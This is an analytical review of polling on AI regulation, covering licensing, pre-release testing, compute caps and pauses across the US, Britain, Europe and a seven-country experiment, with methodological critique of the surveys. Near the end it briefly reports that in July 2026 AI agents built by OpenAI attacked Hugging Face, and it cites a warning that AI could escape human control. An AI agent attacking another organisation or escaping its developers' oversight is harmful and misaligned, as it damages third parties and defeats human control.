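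Support for oversight varied most among the youngest voters, those aged 18 to 34. It differed by up to 31 points across the eight versions, compared with 20 points among those aged 65 and over. In three versions, fewer than half of the youngest voters chose oversight, although the alternative never had more support. Only 215 respondents were in this age group, so each figure for them has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, and the pattern is more reliable than any single number.

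### Why a ban lost 19 points

The same survey included two questions with an identically worded ban on new data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow data centres with guardrails on their AI systems, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails.

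All 1,007 respondents answered both questions, so at least 19% of them must have chosen the ban over unregulated data centres but not over regulated ones. Those answers can be consistent with stable preferences. A voter who likes regulated data centres best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would choose the ban over unregulated data centres, but would choose regulated data centres over the ban.

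Most voters' answers fit that ranking. In a direct comparison, 73% preferred data centres with guardrails to data centres without AI-specific rules, and 6% preferred those without. If nobody moved towards the ban when guardrails became available, about 38% of voters opposed a local data centre with or without guardrails, and another 19% opposed it only without them.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails, but this is true only when the alternative is an unregulated one. Against a ban, the guardrails option won with 47%, and Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%.

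The guardrails were also broad and could include security standards, transparency rules and retraining for workers. They did not mention electricity bills or water, so perhaps some voters just liked the idea of oversight. Other conditions may also reduce opposition. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, describes opinion as "deeply fluid" and finds voters receptive to data centres that run on clean energy. That finding serves Climate Power's interests, but it fits the same pattern of conditional opposition.

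Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, the closest the survey came to a compute cap, fell far more when the alternative changed. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, support for the ban was 42 points lower, at 21%, compared with 66% for guardrails.

In the institute's January 2025 poll, 48% preferred a similar ban to no regulation and 20% preferred it to certification by a government board. About 17 months later, support for the ban had risen by 15 points when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 1 point when the alternative was a regulated industry. Although the samples and wording differed somewhat, Americans seem to have become much less willing to leave AI unregulated but no keener to stop its growth.

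### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a much slower method. Respondents read a briefing and judge strongly worded arguments for and against a proposal before giving a verdict. Experts from both sides of the debate check beforehand that the text is accurate and the arguments are the strongest available. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the programme's first survey on AI regulation, which covered 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. The programme repeated many of the questions with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025.

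One proposal would require certain AI programs to pass a test before they could go into general use. In 2025, majorities of 59% to 69% found the various arguments against such regulation convincing, according to Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yet 79% favoured the test in the end, close to the 81% in 2024.

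People can find an argument convincing without being won over by it, especially if they find the reply more convincing. In the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most convincing objection was that federal officials could insert their own bias into the tests. 69% of respondents found it convincing, but only 25% found it *very* convincing. The most convincing argument in favour was that AI programs had already caused widespread and irreversible harm, for example by wrongly accusing thousands of people of unemployment fraud. 84% found it convincing, and 47% found it very convincing. Across all ten arguments, the share who answered "very convincing" ranged from 33% to 47% for arguments in favour and from 19% to 25% for arguments against.

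The programme's respondents also rated how acceptable the test was, from 0 (not at all acceptable) through 5 (just tolerable) to 10 (very acceptable). Few surveys on AI come as close to measuring acceptance as well as support. Seventy per cent of respondents gave a score above 5, 15% gave exactly 5, and 15% gave less. So 85% found the test at least tolerable, compared with the 79% who favoured it, which means that at least about 6% could tolerate the test without favouring it. Some of the support was also soft, because at least 9% favoured the test but rated it no better than tolerable.

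However, the proposal covered programs that make important decisions about people, not frontier models. Such programs might decide whether a bank grants a loan, an insurer pays for treatment or an employer hires an applicant. The tests would check for bias, poor security and breaches of regulations. The proposal is very close to a licence in form, since a program that failed "would not be approved for general use", which is a clearer veto than anything in the AI Policy Institute's eight questions. But someone who wants a test for software that could refuse her a mortgage might feel differently about a chatbot she already uses and likes.

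A separate 2024 question was closer to frontier AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 77% favoured an international agency for large-scale AI projects, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats. The agency would set standards and could inspect projects to check that developers met them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. The proposal did not limit computing power or require developers to get permission to train a model.

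That intrusive agency was 22 points more popular than the shared standards the AI Policy Institute asked about in its 2026 survey, even though the standards sound much milder. The surveys differed in year, sample and method, so the warning about China may or may not explain the gap.

Neither Maryland survey had a comparison group that answered without reading the material, so the effect of the briefing is unknown. The results do show that a large majority can read a serious case against regulation, find some merit in it and still want the regulation.

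### Why the answers move

One cause is agreement bias, the tendency to say yes, which probably raised some of the figures in the 2023 AIMS survey. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The three most popular ideas in the AI Policy Institute's June survey were all presented as agree-or-disagree statements without a counterargument. An "off switch" for the most powerful systems got 86% agreement. A statement that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it got 84%, but people who accepted only one of those two claims had no suitable answer. The third statement, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, got 82%.

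A forced choice avoids this problem because respondents have no statement to agree with. That is a reason to rely more on the finding that 65% preferred required review to voluntary review than on any figure above 80%.

People also form opinions on the spot. Hardly anyone has a settled view about who should test a frontier model, so a respondent who has to answer in a few seconds uses whatever comes to mind, such as a news story about hacking or a general dislike of large companies or the government. The question itself affects which of these she thinks of. The same Californian might sincerely oppose SB 1047 after reading about lost jobs and bureaucrats, and sincerely support it after reading about biological weapons.

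This is more likely when respondents know little. In Maryland's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Among independents the figure was 46%, and only 63% of them favoured the test, compared with more than 80% of Republicans and of Democrats. Rosenblatt found that 87% of likely voters in California had recently heard at least some news about AI, but hearing about AI doesn't mean knowing what a particular bill would do. Dreksler and colleagues note that many surveys presuppose familiarity with AI without measuring it.

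Opinion can shift quickly when people start to learn about a new subject, as it did with data centres. In 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 36% of Americans favoured a data centre in their community, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center then found that opposition rose from 49% to 61% over four months of 2026. Annenberg asked a probability-based panel the same questions each time, so a change of wording can't explain the rise. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

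The desire for more regulation thus seems much more stable than opinion about a specific measure. The polls also differ far more on the size of the majority than on which side has it. In the joint SB 1047 poll, the June 2026 survey and both Maryland surveys, oversight stayed ahead even when respondents read the case against it. It lost in Rosenblatt's poll, where respondents read almost nothing in its favour. The AI Policy Institute chose many of the arguments, and a tougher opponent might have found stronger ones against oversight, but Ball had a say in the California wording and the result there was similar. It is reasonable to conclude that most voters want some oversight of AI, but there is much less reason to believe that 78% of them, or any other exact share, would support a particular bill.

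### Would people vote on it?

A person can favour a rule without it affecting her vote. She may want the government to review frontier models and still choose her senator based on the cost of housing. To find out how much AI matters to her, a pollster has to compare it with other issues, either by asking which issue matters most or by offering a choice between candidates who differ on several of them.

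The surveys on oversight mostly don't measure how much respondents care about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can predict that without caring much themselves. Respondents had also just answered several questions about AI, which would make the subject seem important to almost anyone. When the institute published its SB 1047 polls in 2024, it acknowledged that AI was less salient than other topics.

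Some polls measured strength of feeling, though only about the rules on their own. In Rosenblatt's poll, 11% strongly supported SB 1047 and 21% strongly opposed it, so about two-thirds of Californians had no strong view even after a very slanted description. Verasight's 2025 survey found stronger feeling in favour of restrictions, with 36% strongly supporting a pause on the most powerful systems.

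SB 1047 illustrates why strength of feeling matters. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024 and it had majority support in the joint poll in mid-September, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its opponents were few but cared a great deal. The American Prospect reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with personal ties to the governor, that the startup accelerator Y Combinator began formal lobbying in California for the first time, and that eight Democratic members of Congress urged a veto. Voters who mildly favour a rule put much less pressure on a governor, unless he expects them to remember the issue at the next election.

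## Do people in other countries want the same rules?

People in Britain and the EU answer questions about AI rules much as Americans do. Large majorities want checks on powerful models, and about half want a pause when the alternative is to continue development. People in China and India seem less inclined to put safety ahead of innovation, though nearly all the evidence from both countries comes from a single study. Pollsters asked Britons about licensing by name in one survey, but they don't appear to have asked anyone outside the United States about a numerical compute cap or a ban on publishing model weights.

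### An experiment in seven countries

The widest comparison comes from two Swedish political scientists, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals: three about AI at work, three about policing and three about war. Each proposal was written by either government authorities or technology firms, aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

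A proposal's aim mattered most. Aiming for safety rather than innovation raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Having government rather than firms write the rules raised it by only 2.9 points, as did making the rules international rather than national.

The 12.5 points understate the preference for safety over innovation because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. If *p* is the share who picked the safety proposal in the other 57%, the overall effect should be 0.57 × (2*p* − 1). Setting that equal to 0.125 gives a *p* of about 0.61. So when the aims differed, people chose safety over innovation by roughly 61% to 39%, a clear but moderate lead. The same calculation gives government about 52.5% and firms 47.5%.

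The preference for government authorship is weak in other ways too. Respondents favoured government over firms by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in war, but showed no clear preference in the workplace. The preference was also 4 points stronger in the second topic a person saw than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged 2.9 points across all three, it must have been only about half a point in the first, so many respondents apparently developed the preference while taking the survey.

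The American results seem surprising given the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which likely voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. In the experiment, government authorship added only 2.8 points among Americans. The institute asked almost entirely about who should be in charge, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also saw what each rule was for. Perhaps many Americans would accept company-written rules if they believed the rules would make them safer.

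Most of these preferences were mild. On the published estimates, the least popular combination, national rules written by firms to promote innovation, has an average rating of about 4.5 out of 7, and the most popular averages about 4.8. Both are above the midpoint of 4, which hints at broad acceptance, but respondents could not choose to have no regulation at all.

### How the countries differ

The table gives average agreement that AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7, followed by the three effects in percentage points. A minus sign means the feature made a proposal less popular. An asterisk marks an effect whose 95% margin of error includes zero.

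| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety, not innovation | Firms, not government | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
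| China | 5.59 | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, which slightly overstates the results from China and India. Both effects are just short of statistical significance in the main analysis, although they are significant without the survey weights. The Chinese estimate is fairly precise, with a plausible range from about zero to 3 points, so any preference for safety there is small. The Indian range is wider, from about zero to 6 points, so the preference there could be larger.

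China also had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to national differences in how people use rating scales. But the combination shows that people can want the state to direct AI without wanting caution, since they may still want it to develop quickly.

Only Brazil had a statistically clear preference for rules written by firms, and it was slight. Respondents in China favored government rules by more than 10 points. People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to tell a pollster that they prefer private companies to the government, so caution may explain some of that gap.

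China was also the only country where respondents preferred national rules, while Americans showed no clear preference between national and international ones. This is awkward for the compute cap that Scher and colleagues propose under a treaty led by the United States and China. The experiment didn't cover such a treaty, but its results give no sign that the public in either country prefers international rules for their own sake.

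Lundgren and Tallberg offer explanations for these differences, all of them conjecture:

- People in China and India may care more about growth, because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development.
- Brazilians and South Africans may be more open to private rules because their governments are less well equipped to regulate complex technology.
- People in China and the United States may be protecting their countries' lead in AI.
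- Firms may seem the natural regulators at work because they run the systems there, while international rules appeal more in war because its dangers cross borders.

The survey's data suggest some simpler explanations. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, and across the whole sample people who saw less risk had a weaker preference for safety. Optimism might therefore explain much of the Chinese result without any special desire for growth. South Africans trusted technology companies more than their government, which could explain their openness to private rules. But Indians also trusted companies more, and they showed no preference for firms. With only seven countries, many explanations can fit the data and are hard to rule out.

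Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an "elite" group, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government authorship was 8.6 points stronger. Officials and executives mostly come from this group, so they may misjudge what other people want. The comparison was exploratory and wasn't in the plan the researchers registered in advance.

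The samples came from online panels, which is a particular problem in India. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had a low level of education, and the pollster counted some people as many as 17 times to compensate. The survey also included a trick question that told people to ignore what it seemed to ask and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". In India 53% failed it, compared with 39% overall. Excluding everyone who failed made the overall preferences slightly stronger, so inattention probably didn't create them.

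#### What the experiment says about frontier models

Nobody in this experiment judged a licence, a compute cap or a release restriction. A warehouse worker might choose the safety proposal because she doesn't want software to take her job. She might have no opinion on whether OpenAI should need permission to train its next model. "Safety" is also an attractive word, and the proposals didn't mention higher prices or slower access to new products.

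For the same reason, the experiment only loosely supports Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that governments are out of step with their citizens. Lundgren and Tallberg match the American approach to the least popular combination and the EU's AI Act to the most popular one, which combines safety, government and international rules. Their estimates imply that people would choose the popular combination about 59% of the time and the unpopular one about 41%. But a respondent who liked those three labels might dislike much of the actual AI Act.

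### British polls on licensing and testing

British polls cover rules for frontier models much more directly. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 71% supported a licensing regime and 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute. BGR reported that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

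Support for proof of safety was 16 points higher than support for a licence, a wider gap than the one between review and a veto in Verasight's American survey. The 71% support for licensing is close to the 73% of Americans who chose board certification over no regulation a few days later, but the similarity is partly coincidental, because the American question was a forced choice and ControlAI reports simple support.

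Of the British respondents, 76% supported monitoring large compute clusters, though monitoring would not limit how large a model a company could train. The proposal closest to a limit on capability was a ban on AI smarter than humans, which 60% supported. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 American survey, 63% supported a similar ban.

British and American opinion also looks similar on international oversight. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* describes an earlier YouGov poll in which 78% supported a global watchdog for AI and 8% opposed it. In the University of Maryland's 2024 survey, 77% of American voters favoured an international agency with inspection powers.

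Evidence on release restrictions is sparse. The Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024) reports that most British adults supported limits on exporting advanced AI technology. Like the American question on exports, this one concerned a rule that would mainly affect foreigners.

A question about medicine did mention a drawback for users. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* found that 76% wanted official approval for AI tools used in patient care, even if this slowed their adoption, while 17% thought doctors should be free to choose tools without it. Patients already expect drugs to be approved, though, so approval may seem more natural for medical AI than for chatbots.

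### Pauses in Europe and North America

The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. It asked them all to choose between pausing further AI development to reduce risks, because AI was already good enough, and continuing it to gain significant benefits. Across the six countries, 45.1% to 50.8% supported a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% supported continuing, according to the Ukrainian news report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

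Americans were in the middle of that range. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% of them wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Support was about 20 points higher in the American polls that asked only about a pause. The wording may explain some of that difference, because a cancer patient, for example, might think today's AI is nowhere near "good enough" and still want developers to stop until their models are safe.

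To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. Yet Germans had the second-strongest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. People can evidently prefer rules that aim at safety without wanting to stop development.

A second British poll from the same month gave respondents more options. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% would pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18% would stop development altogether. The combined 55% is close to Public First's 51% for Britain, and about two-thirds of that 55% chose the conditional pause. Both polls followed a burst of warnings from people inside AI companies, so support may fall as those warnings get less coverage.

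The best recent figure for the EU as a whole comes from a more general question in the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), where 80% thought AI development should be carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this constrained developers. The constraint falls on developers, so respondents could agree without giving anything up. In the same survey, which womandigital.es' *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) dates to February and March, 80% thought it important to make the EU a global leader in technological infrastructure. Many Europeans must therefore want both, and a compute cap could force them to choose.

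Opinion in Europe may also be less settled than the 80% suggests. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary on a nine-country survey, reports that 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. According to the commentary, the public wants rules rather than bans.

### Australia and Asia

Australians' answers depend on the options a poll offers, much as Americans' do. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), part of a campaign for safe AI, the most popular approach was a balanced one that would protect people and allow innovation. When the pollster removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones.

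No major survey in Asia appears to have covered approval before release, limits on computing power or a pause on frontier models. Evidence from China would be especially useful because researchers could ask people about the country's security assessments, a rule they already live under.

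## How do fear of AI and a personal stake in it shape support?

People who fear AI more tend to want more rules for it, but the link is weak. In Germany, where about 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, the people most afraid of losing control of it were only 2 or 3 percentage points more likely to want them than the least afraid. A personal stake doesn't seem to matter much either. Regular users are more enthusiastic about AI than other people are, but there is little sign that they object more to regulation.

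Most of this evidence is correlational, so fear may not cause support. The best causal evidence comes from a survey on workplace AI, in which demand for strict rules depended on what people were told would accompany the job losses.

### How fear could lead to support

Suppose a person thinks that a harm has probability *p* and severity *h*. She also thinks that a rule would remove a fraction *r* of the risk and would cost her *c*. If she simply weighed costs against benefits, she would favour the rule when

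*p* × *h* × *r* > *c*

More fear means a higher *p* or *h*, which strengthens the case for the rule. But if *r* is close to zero, fear makes almost no difference. For example, someone terrified of superintelligence but sure China would build it anyway has little reason to want an American compute cap.

Many Americans may fear AI and still want their country to develop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

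Different fears justify different rules. A translator who expects to lose her job might want limits on how employers use AI, which a licence for frontier models would not provide. Fear that criminals will use AI is a reason to restrict who can have a model. If the danger is a model that escapes its developer's control, a check before release may come too late, so it makes more sense to require permission before training. Someone who expects no particular disaster might still want a delay because nobody can predict what a new model will do.

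### Which fears go with support for restrictions?

Americans seem to worry most about other people misusing AI. CBS News found more concern about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting alone. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about eight possible results of AI development. Nearly 58% were very or extremely concerned about fake photos and audio in elections, while 32% were that concerned about medical care from a robot.

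But people who fear AI don't necessarily want restrictions. The Blaze reports that in Public First's September 2026 poll for Politico, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have wanted a milder rule, such as licensing, which the question did not offer.

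An earlier UK government survey in several countries asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. At least 47% of Germans therefore took neither side. Extinction may be too remote for many people to have a view on it.

Palm and colleagues came closest to measuring concern about unpredictability. They asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, which is also close to asking about a release restriction. On seven-point scales, each extra point of agreement was associated with 0.22 points more concern about AI but only 0.07 points less support for developing it. People can apparently want releases delayed and still support AI development.

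#### Harm to oneself and harm to society

More people worry about AI's effect on employment overall than about their own livelihoods, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a Brookings review of opinion research. Concern about employment overall is common around the world. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and inequality in a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries.

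In the CBS News survey, worry about jobs was especially common among people who thought the government should restrict AI. But people who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. A general dislike of AI or a general distrust of big companies could therefore explain both the worry about jobs and the support for restrictions.

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people a reason to worry. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had Americans consider a story about automation, but it did not increase their support for government intervention. She attributes this to how vulnerable they felt and their views on fairness.

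In *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) tested a common theory that exposure to automation makes people feel at risk and so want more protection from the state. They randomly assigned 1,041 working-age British adults to do three work tasks with or without generative AI. The theory apparently did not hold up well. In the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, Haslberger concludes that people consider more than self-interest, and the researchers plan to study whether the link between risk and demand for protection "might return".

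Neither experiment was about licensing or any other rule for frontier models. But both give some reason to doubt that people will demand government action just because AI threatens their own jobs.

### The German network study

Surveys usually find that people who see more risk want more restrictions. Bullock and colleagues found this in the AIMS survey, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw more risk had a stronger preference for safety. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) looked more closely at how such beliefs are related, using 1,506 telephone interviews that the polling firm forsa conducted for the German government on 26–28 June 2023. The interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, so the answers measure approval of regulation in general.

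Cremaschi and colleagues built a Bayesian network, which is a map of how the answers to different questions depend on one another. Each question is a point on the map. An arrow from question A to question B means that the probabilities for B depend directly on the answer to A, and A is then called a "parent" of B. Multiplying the probabilities for every question gives the probability of any complete set of answers:

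P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The arrows missing from the map are also informative. Suppose one arrow runs from fear of AI to the opinion that existing rules are too weak, and another from that opinion to support for regulation, but none runs directly from fear to support. Then if we already know what a person thinks of the existing rules, learning how afraid she is doesn't help us predict whether she supports regulation.

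A computer searched for the set of arrows that best fitted the data without making the map too complicated. It repeated the search on 2,000 resamples of the data, and the researchers kept the arrows that appeared consistently. They also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any from an opinion about AI to a person's age or vote, so the arrows partly reflect their assumptions. The arrows also don't prove that one belief causes another.

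#### The beliefs closest to support

Three answers had direct arrows to support for legal requirements:

- **Opinion of the EU's AI regulation, then still a proposal.** Support was 93% among people who thought it was not strict enough, 92% among those who thought it appropriate and 73% among those who thought it too strict.
- **Voting intention.** Support was 94% among left-wing voters and 88% among right-wing voters.
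- **Recent media exposure.** Support was 92% among people who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media and 82% among those who had not.

Fear that AI would become uncontrollable was common, with 40% strongly agreeing that they felt it and another 30% agreeing somewhat. In the model, this fear was linked to support only indirectly, through opinions of the EU regulation. Of the people who strongly agreed, 48% thought the regulation was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Combining these figures with the level of support in each opinion group implies that about 91% of the most fearful and 88% of the least fearful wanted legal requirements.

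Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU regulation explain 32.9% of the variance in support, while fear of losing control explains 0.4%. The 32.9% looks too high. They define the share that a belief *X* explains as

Var(E(*Y* | *X*)) / Var(*Y*)

which compares the variation in average support between groups with the variation between individuals. If *Y* is 1 for people who want legal requirements and 0 for everyone else, the variation between individuals is 0.90 × 0.10, or about 0.09. The published table implies a variation of only about 0.004 between groups with different opinions of the EU regulation, so the share is about 4.5%. The published figure for media exposure is too high by the same factor of about seven. The ranking therefore probably holds, but none of these beliefs predicts support very well.

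Opinion of the EU regulation may also rank first because it measures almost the same thing as support. Someone who thinks a law is not strict enough will naturally say there should be a law. Moreover, 77% of respondents had never heard of the EU regulation, yet only 8% said they didn't know whether it was appropriate. Most respondents therefore can't have been assessing the actual policy, and were more likely expressing a general attitude to regulation. This casts doubt on Cremaschi and colleagues' inference that citizens "critically assess whether current efforts go far enough".

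The researchers also separately analysed respondents who saw AI as at least partly a risk. These respondents had described their worries in their own words, and the survey team sorted their answers into themes, including lost jobs, loss of control, misuse and data security. None of the themes explained any measurable part of the variation in support.

Fear may still affect support for rules on frontier models. About 90% of people already want some legal requirements, so fear can't raise that support much further. It might matter more for a compute cap, on which opinion is much less settled.

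### Jobs and profits in eleven countries

Stefano Sacchi and Gregorio Buzzelli describe a much larger survey in an article for Social Europe (2026). It covered 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. They date it to spring 2024, although elsewhere in the article they give 2024 to 2025. Respondents judged how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, under three scenarios:

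- Workers lose their jobs and firms make no extra profit.
- Workers lose their jobs and firms make higher profits.
- Workers lose their jobs but new jobs also appear.

On average, support for strict regulation was highest when firms gained nothing, lower when profits rose and lowest when there were new jobs. People may have found layoffs that benefited nobody harder to accept than layoffs that benefited shareholders, or they may have assumed that some of the profit would eventually reach other people.

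New jobs made much more difference than profits. They reduced the predicted demand for regulation across the political spectrum. Demand fell below the level of "moderate" regulation among everyone except people on the left, for whom it was close to that level. Ideology was the strongest predictor among respondents' personal characteristics, but the scenario mattered at least as much.

The article doesn't explain whether the researchers assigned the scenarios at random or showed everyone all three. Either way, they chose what changed between the scenarios, so the results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between people's fears and their opinions. If everyone saw all three, though, some may have changed their answers because the contrast suggested they should.

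Demand for strict rules was among the highest in Britain and the United States and tended to be lower in Denmark, Norway and South Korea. Sacchi and Buzzelli suggest that generous unemployment insurance may make people more relaxed about AI at work. That would fit the idea that people want less regulation when they have less to lose, but the countries differ in many other ways.

In the same survey, about 60% of respondents in Italy and South Korea and more than 80% in Britain supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Such an authority could issue licences, but the survey's scenarios concerned AI at work, so they don't measure how people would weigh jobs against a limit on training. A government that blocked a frontier model might lose support if people expected the model to create jobs.

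### Age, gender, knowledge and use

Older Americans are more supportive of AI regulation than younger ones. In a poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May (Fox News, 2026), 84% of those aged 65 and over thought it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 69% of those under 30. In the older group, 88% said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, as did 66% of the younger group. The AI Policy Institute's survey the following month found a similar pattern on testing and review.

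The CBS News survey, by contrast, found that views of AI did not closely follow age. It covered many hopes and fears as well as regulation, so young people may worry about AI nearly as much as older people but be less convinced that government rules are the answer. The German data give this some support. Among people who saw AI as at least partly a risk, 71% of those aged 14 to 29 thought the EU regulation was appropriate, compared with 41% of the whole group.

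Women are more worried about AI than men are. In the study by Palm and colleagues, women scored 0.27 points higher on concern and 0.36 points lower on support for developing AI, after adjusting for other characteristics. Men were also more positive about AI in all nine countries of the survey described in Social Europe, and the commentary there suggests that deepfakes and harassment, which mostly target women, may be part of the reason. But in the German study, sex explained almost none of the variation in support for legal requirements.

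Knowledge made little difference to support in Germany either. Among people who were very interested in AI, 40% had heard of the EU regulation, compared with 7% of those with no interest. But interest in AI explained almost none of the variation in support. Support did differ by 10 points between people who had and hadn't come across AI in the media. Alarming coverage might make people want regulation, or people who follow the news might favour regulation more in general.

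#### Are regular users less willing to restrict AI?

Palm and colleagues found that using a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with 0.86 points more support for developing AI, but only 0.26 points less concern about it. Using these tools may increase support, but attitudes could also affect use, because people who dislike AI have less reason to use it.

People can, however, want more AI development and still support rules. A programmer who uses AI every day, for example, may want better models and also want someone to test them. Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were also nearly as opposed to local data centres as people who didn't use AI.

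The clearest sign of resistance comes from businesses. *Managing the artificial intelligence revolution*, a survey of managers in Danish firms, found that firms that perceived risks from AI were more likely to support regulating it. Firms with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose regulation, even though they were also more likely to express concern about AI. They may understand its dangers better but also expect to pay more of the cost of any rules.

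A general law on AI has little direct effect on an ordinary user, but she would notice if a release restriction took away the model she used for work. The small differences in support between users and non-users may therefore understate how strongly users would react to losing access.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could escape human control. Worry about AI seems to have grown around this time. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18–21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain.

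To connect a change in opinion with the incidents, though, a pollster must have asked the same question shortly before and after them. Otherwise, a difference in wording can look like a trend. In May, 80% of Fox News' respondents prioritized protecting the public over innovation. In September, 73% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents prioritized safe development over staying ahead of other countries. The 7-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that concern about safety fell over the summer, because the two polls offered different alternatives.

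YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Even if YouGov used identical wording both times, three years is far too long to isolate the effect of one summer. If the incidents did cause the rise, they had no visible effect on conservatives, who had seen the same news.

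Opinion can shift as a technology develops. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a representative two-wave Swiss survey in which people were less willing to accept AI in decision-making after the boom. But that was a change in attitudes to using AI, and people might become warier of AI without wanting the law to change.

The repeated poll questions closest to regulation don't settle whether the incidents changed public support for it. Annenberg found no change in the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but it finished interviewing in July, too early to capture most of the reaction. Quinnipiac polled before and after the incidents and found that opposition to local data centres had risen, but concern about electricity bills could easily explain that.

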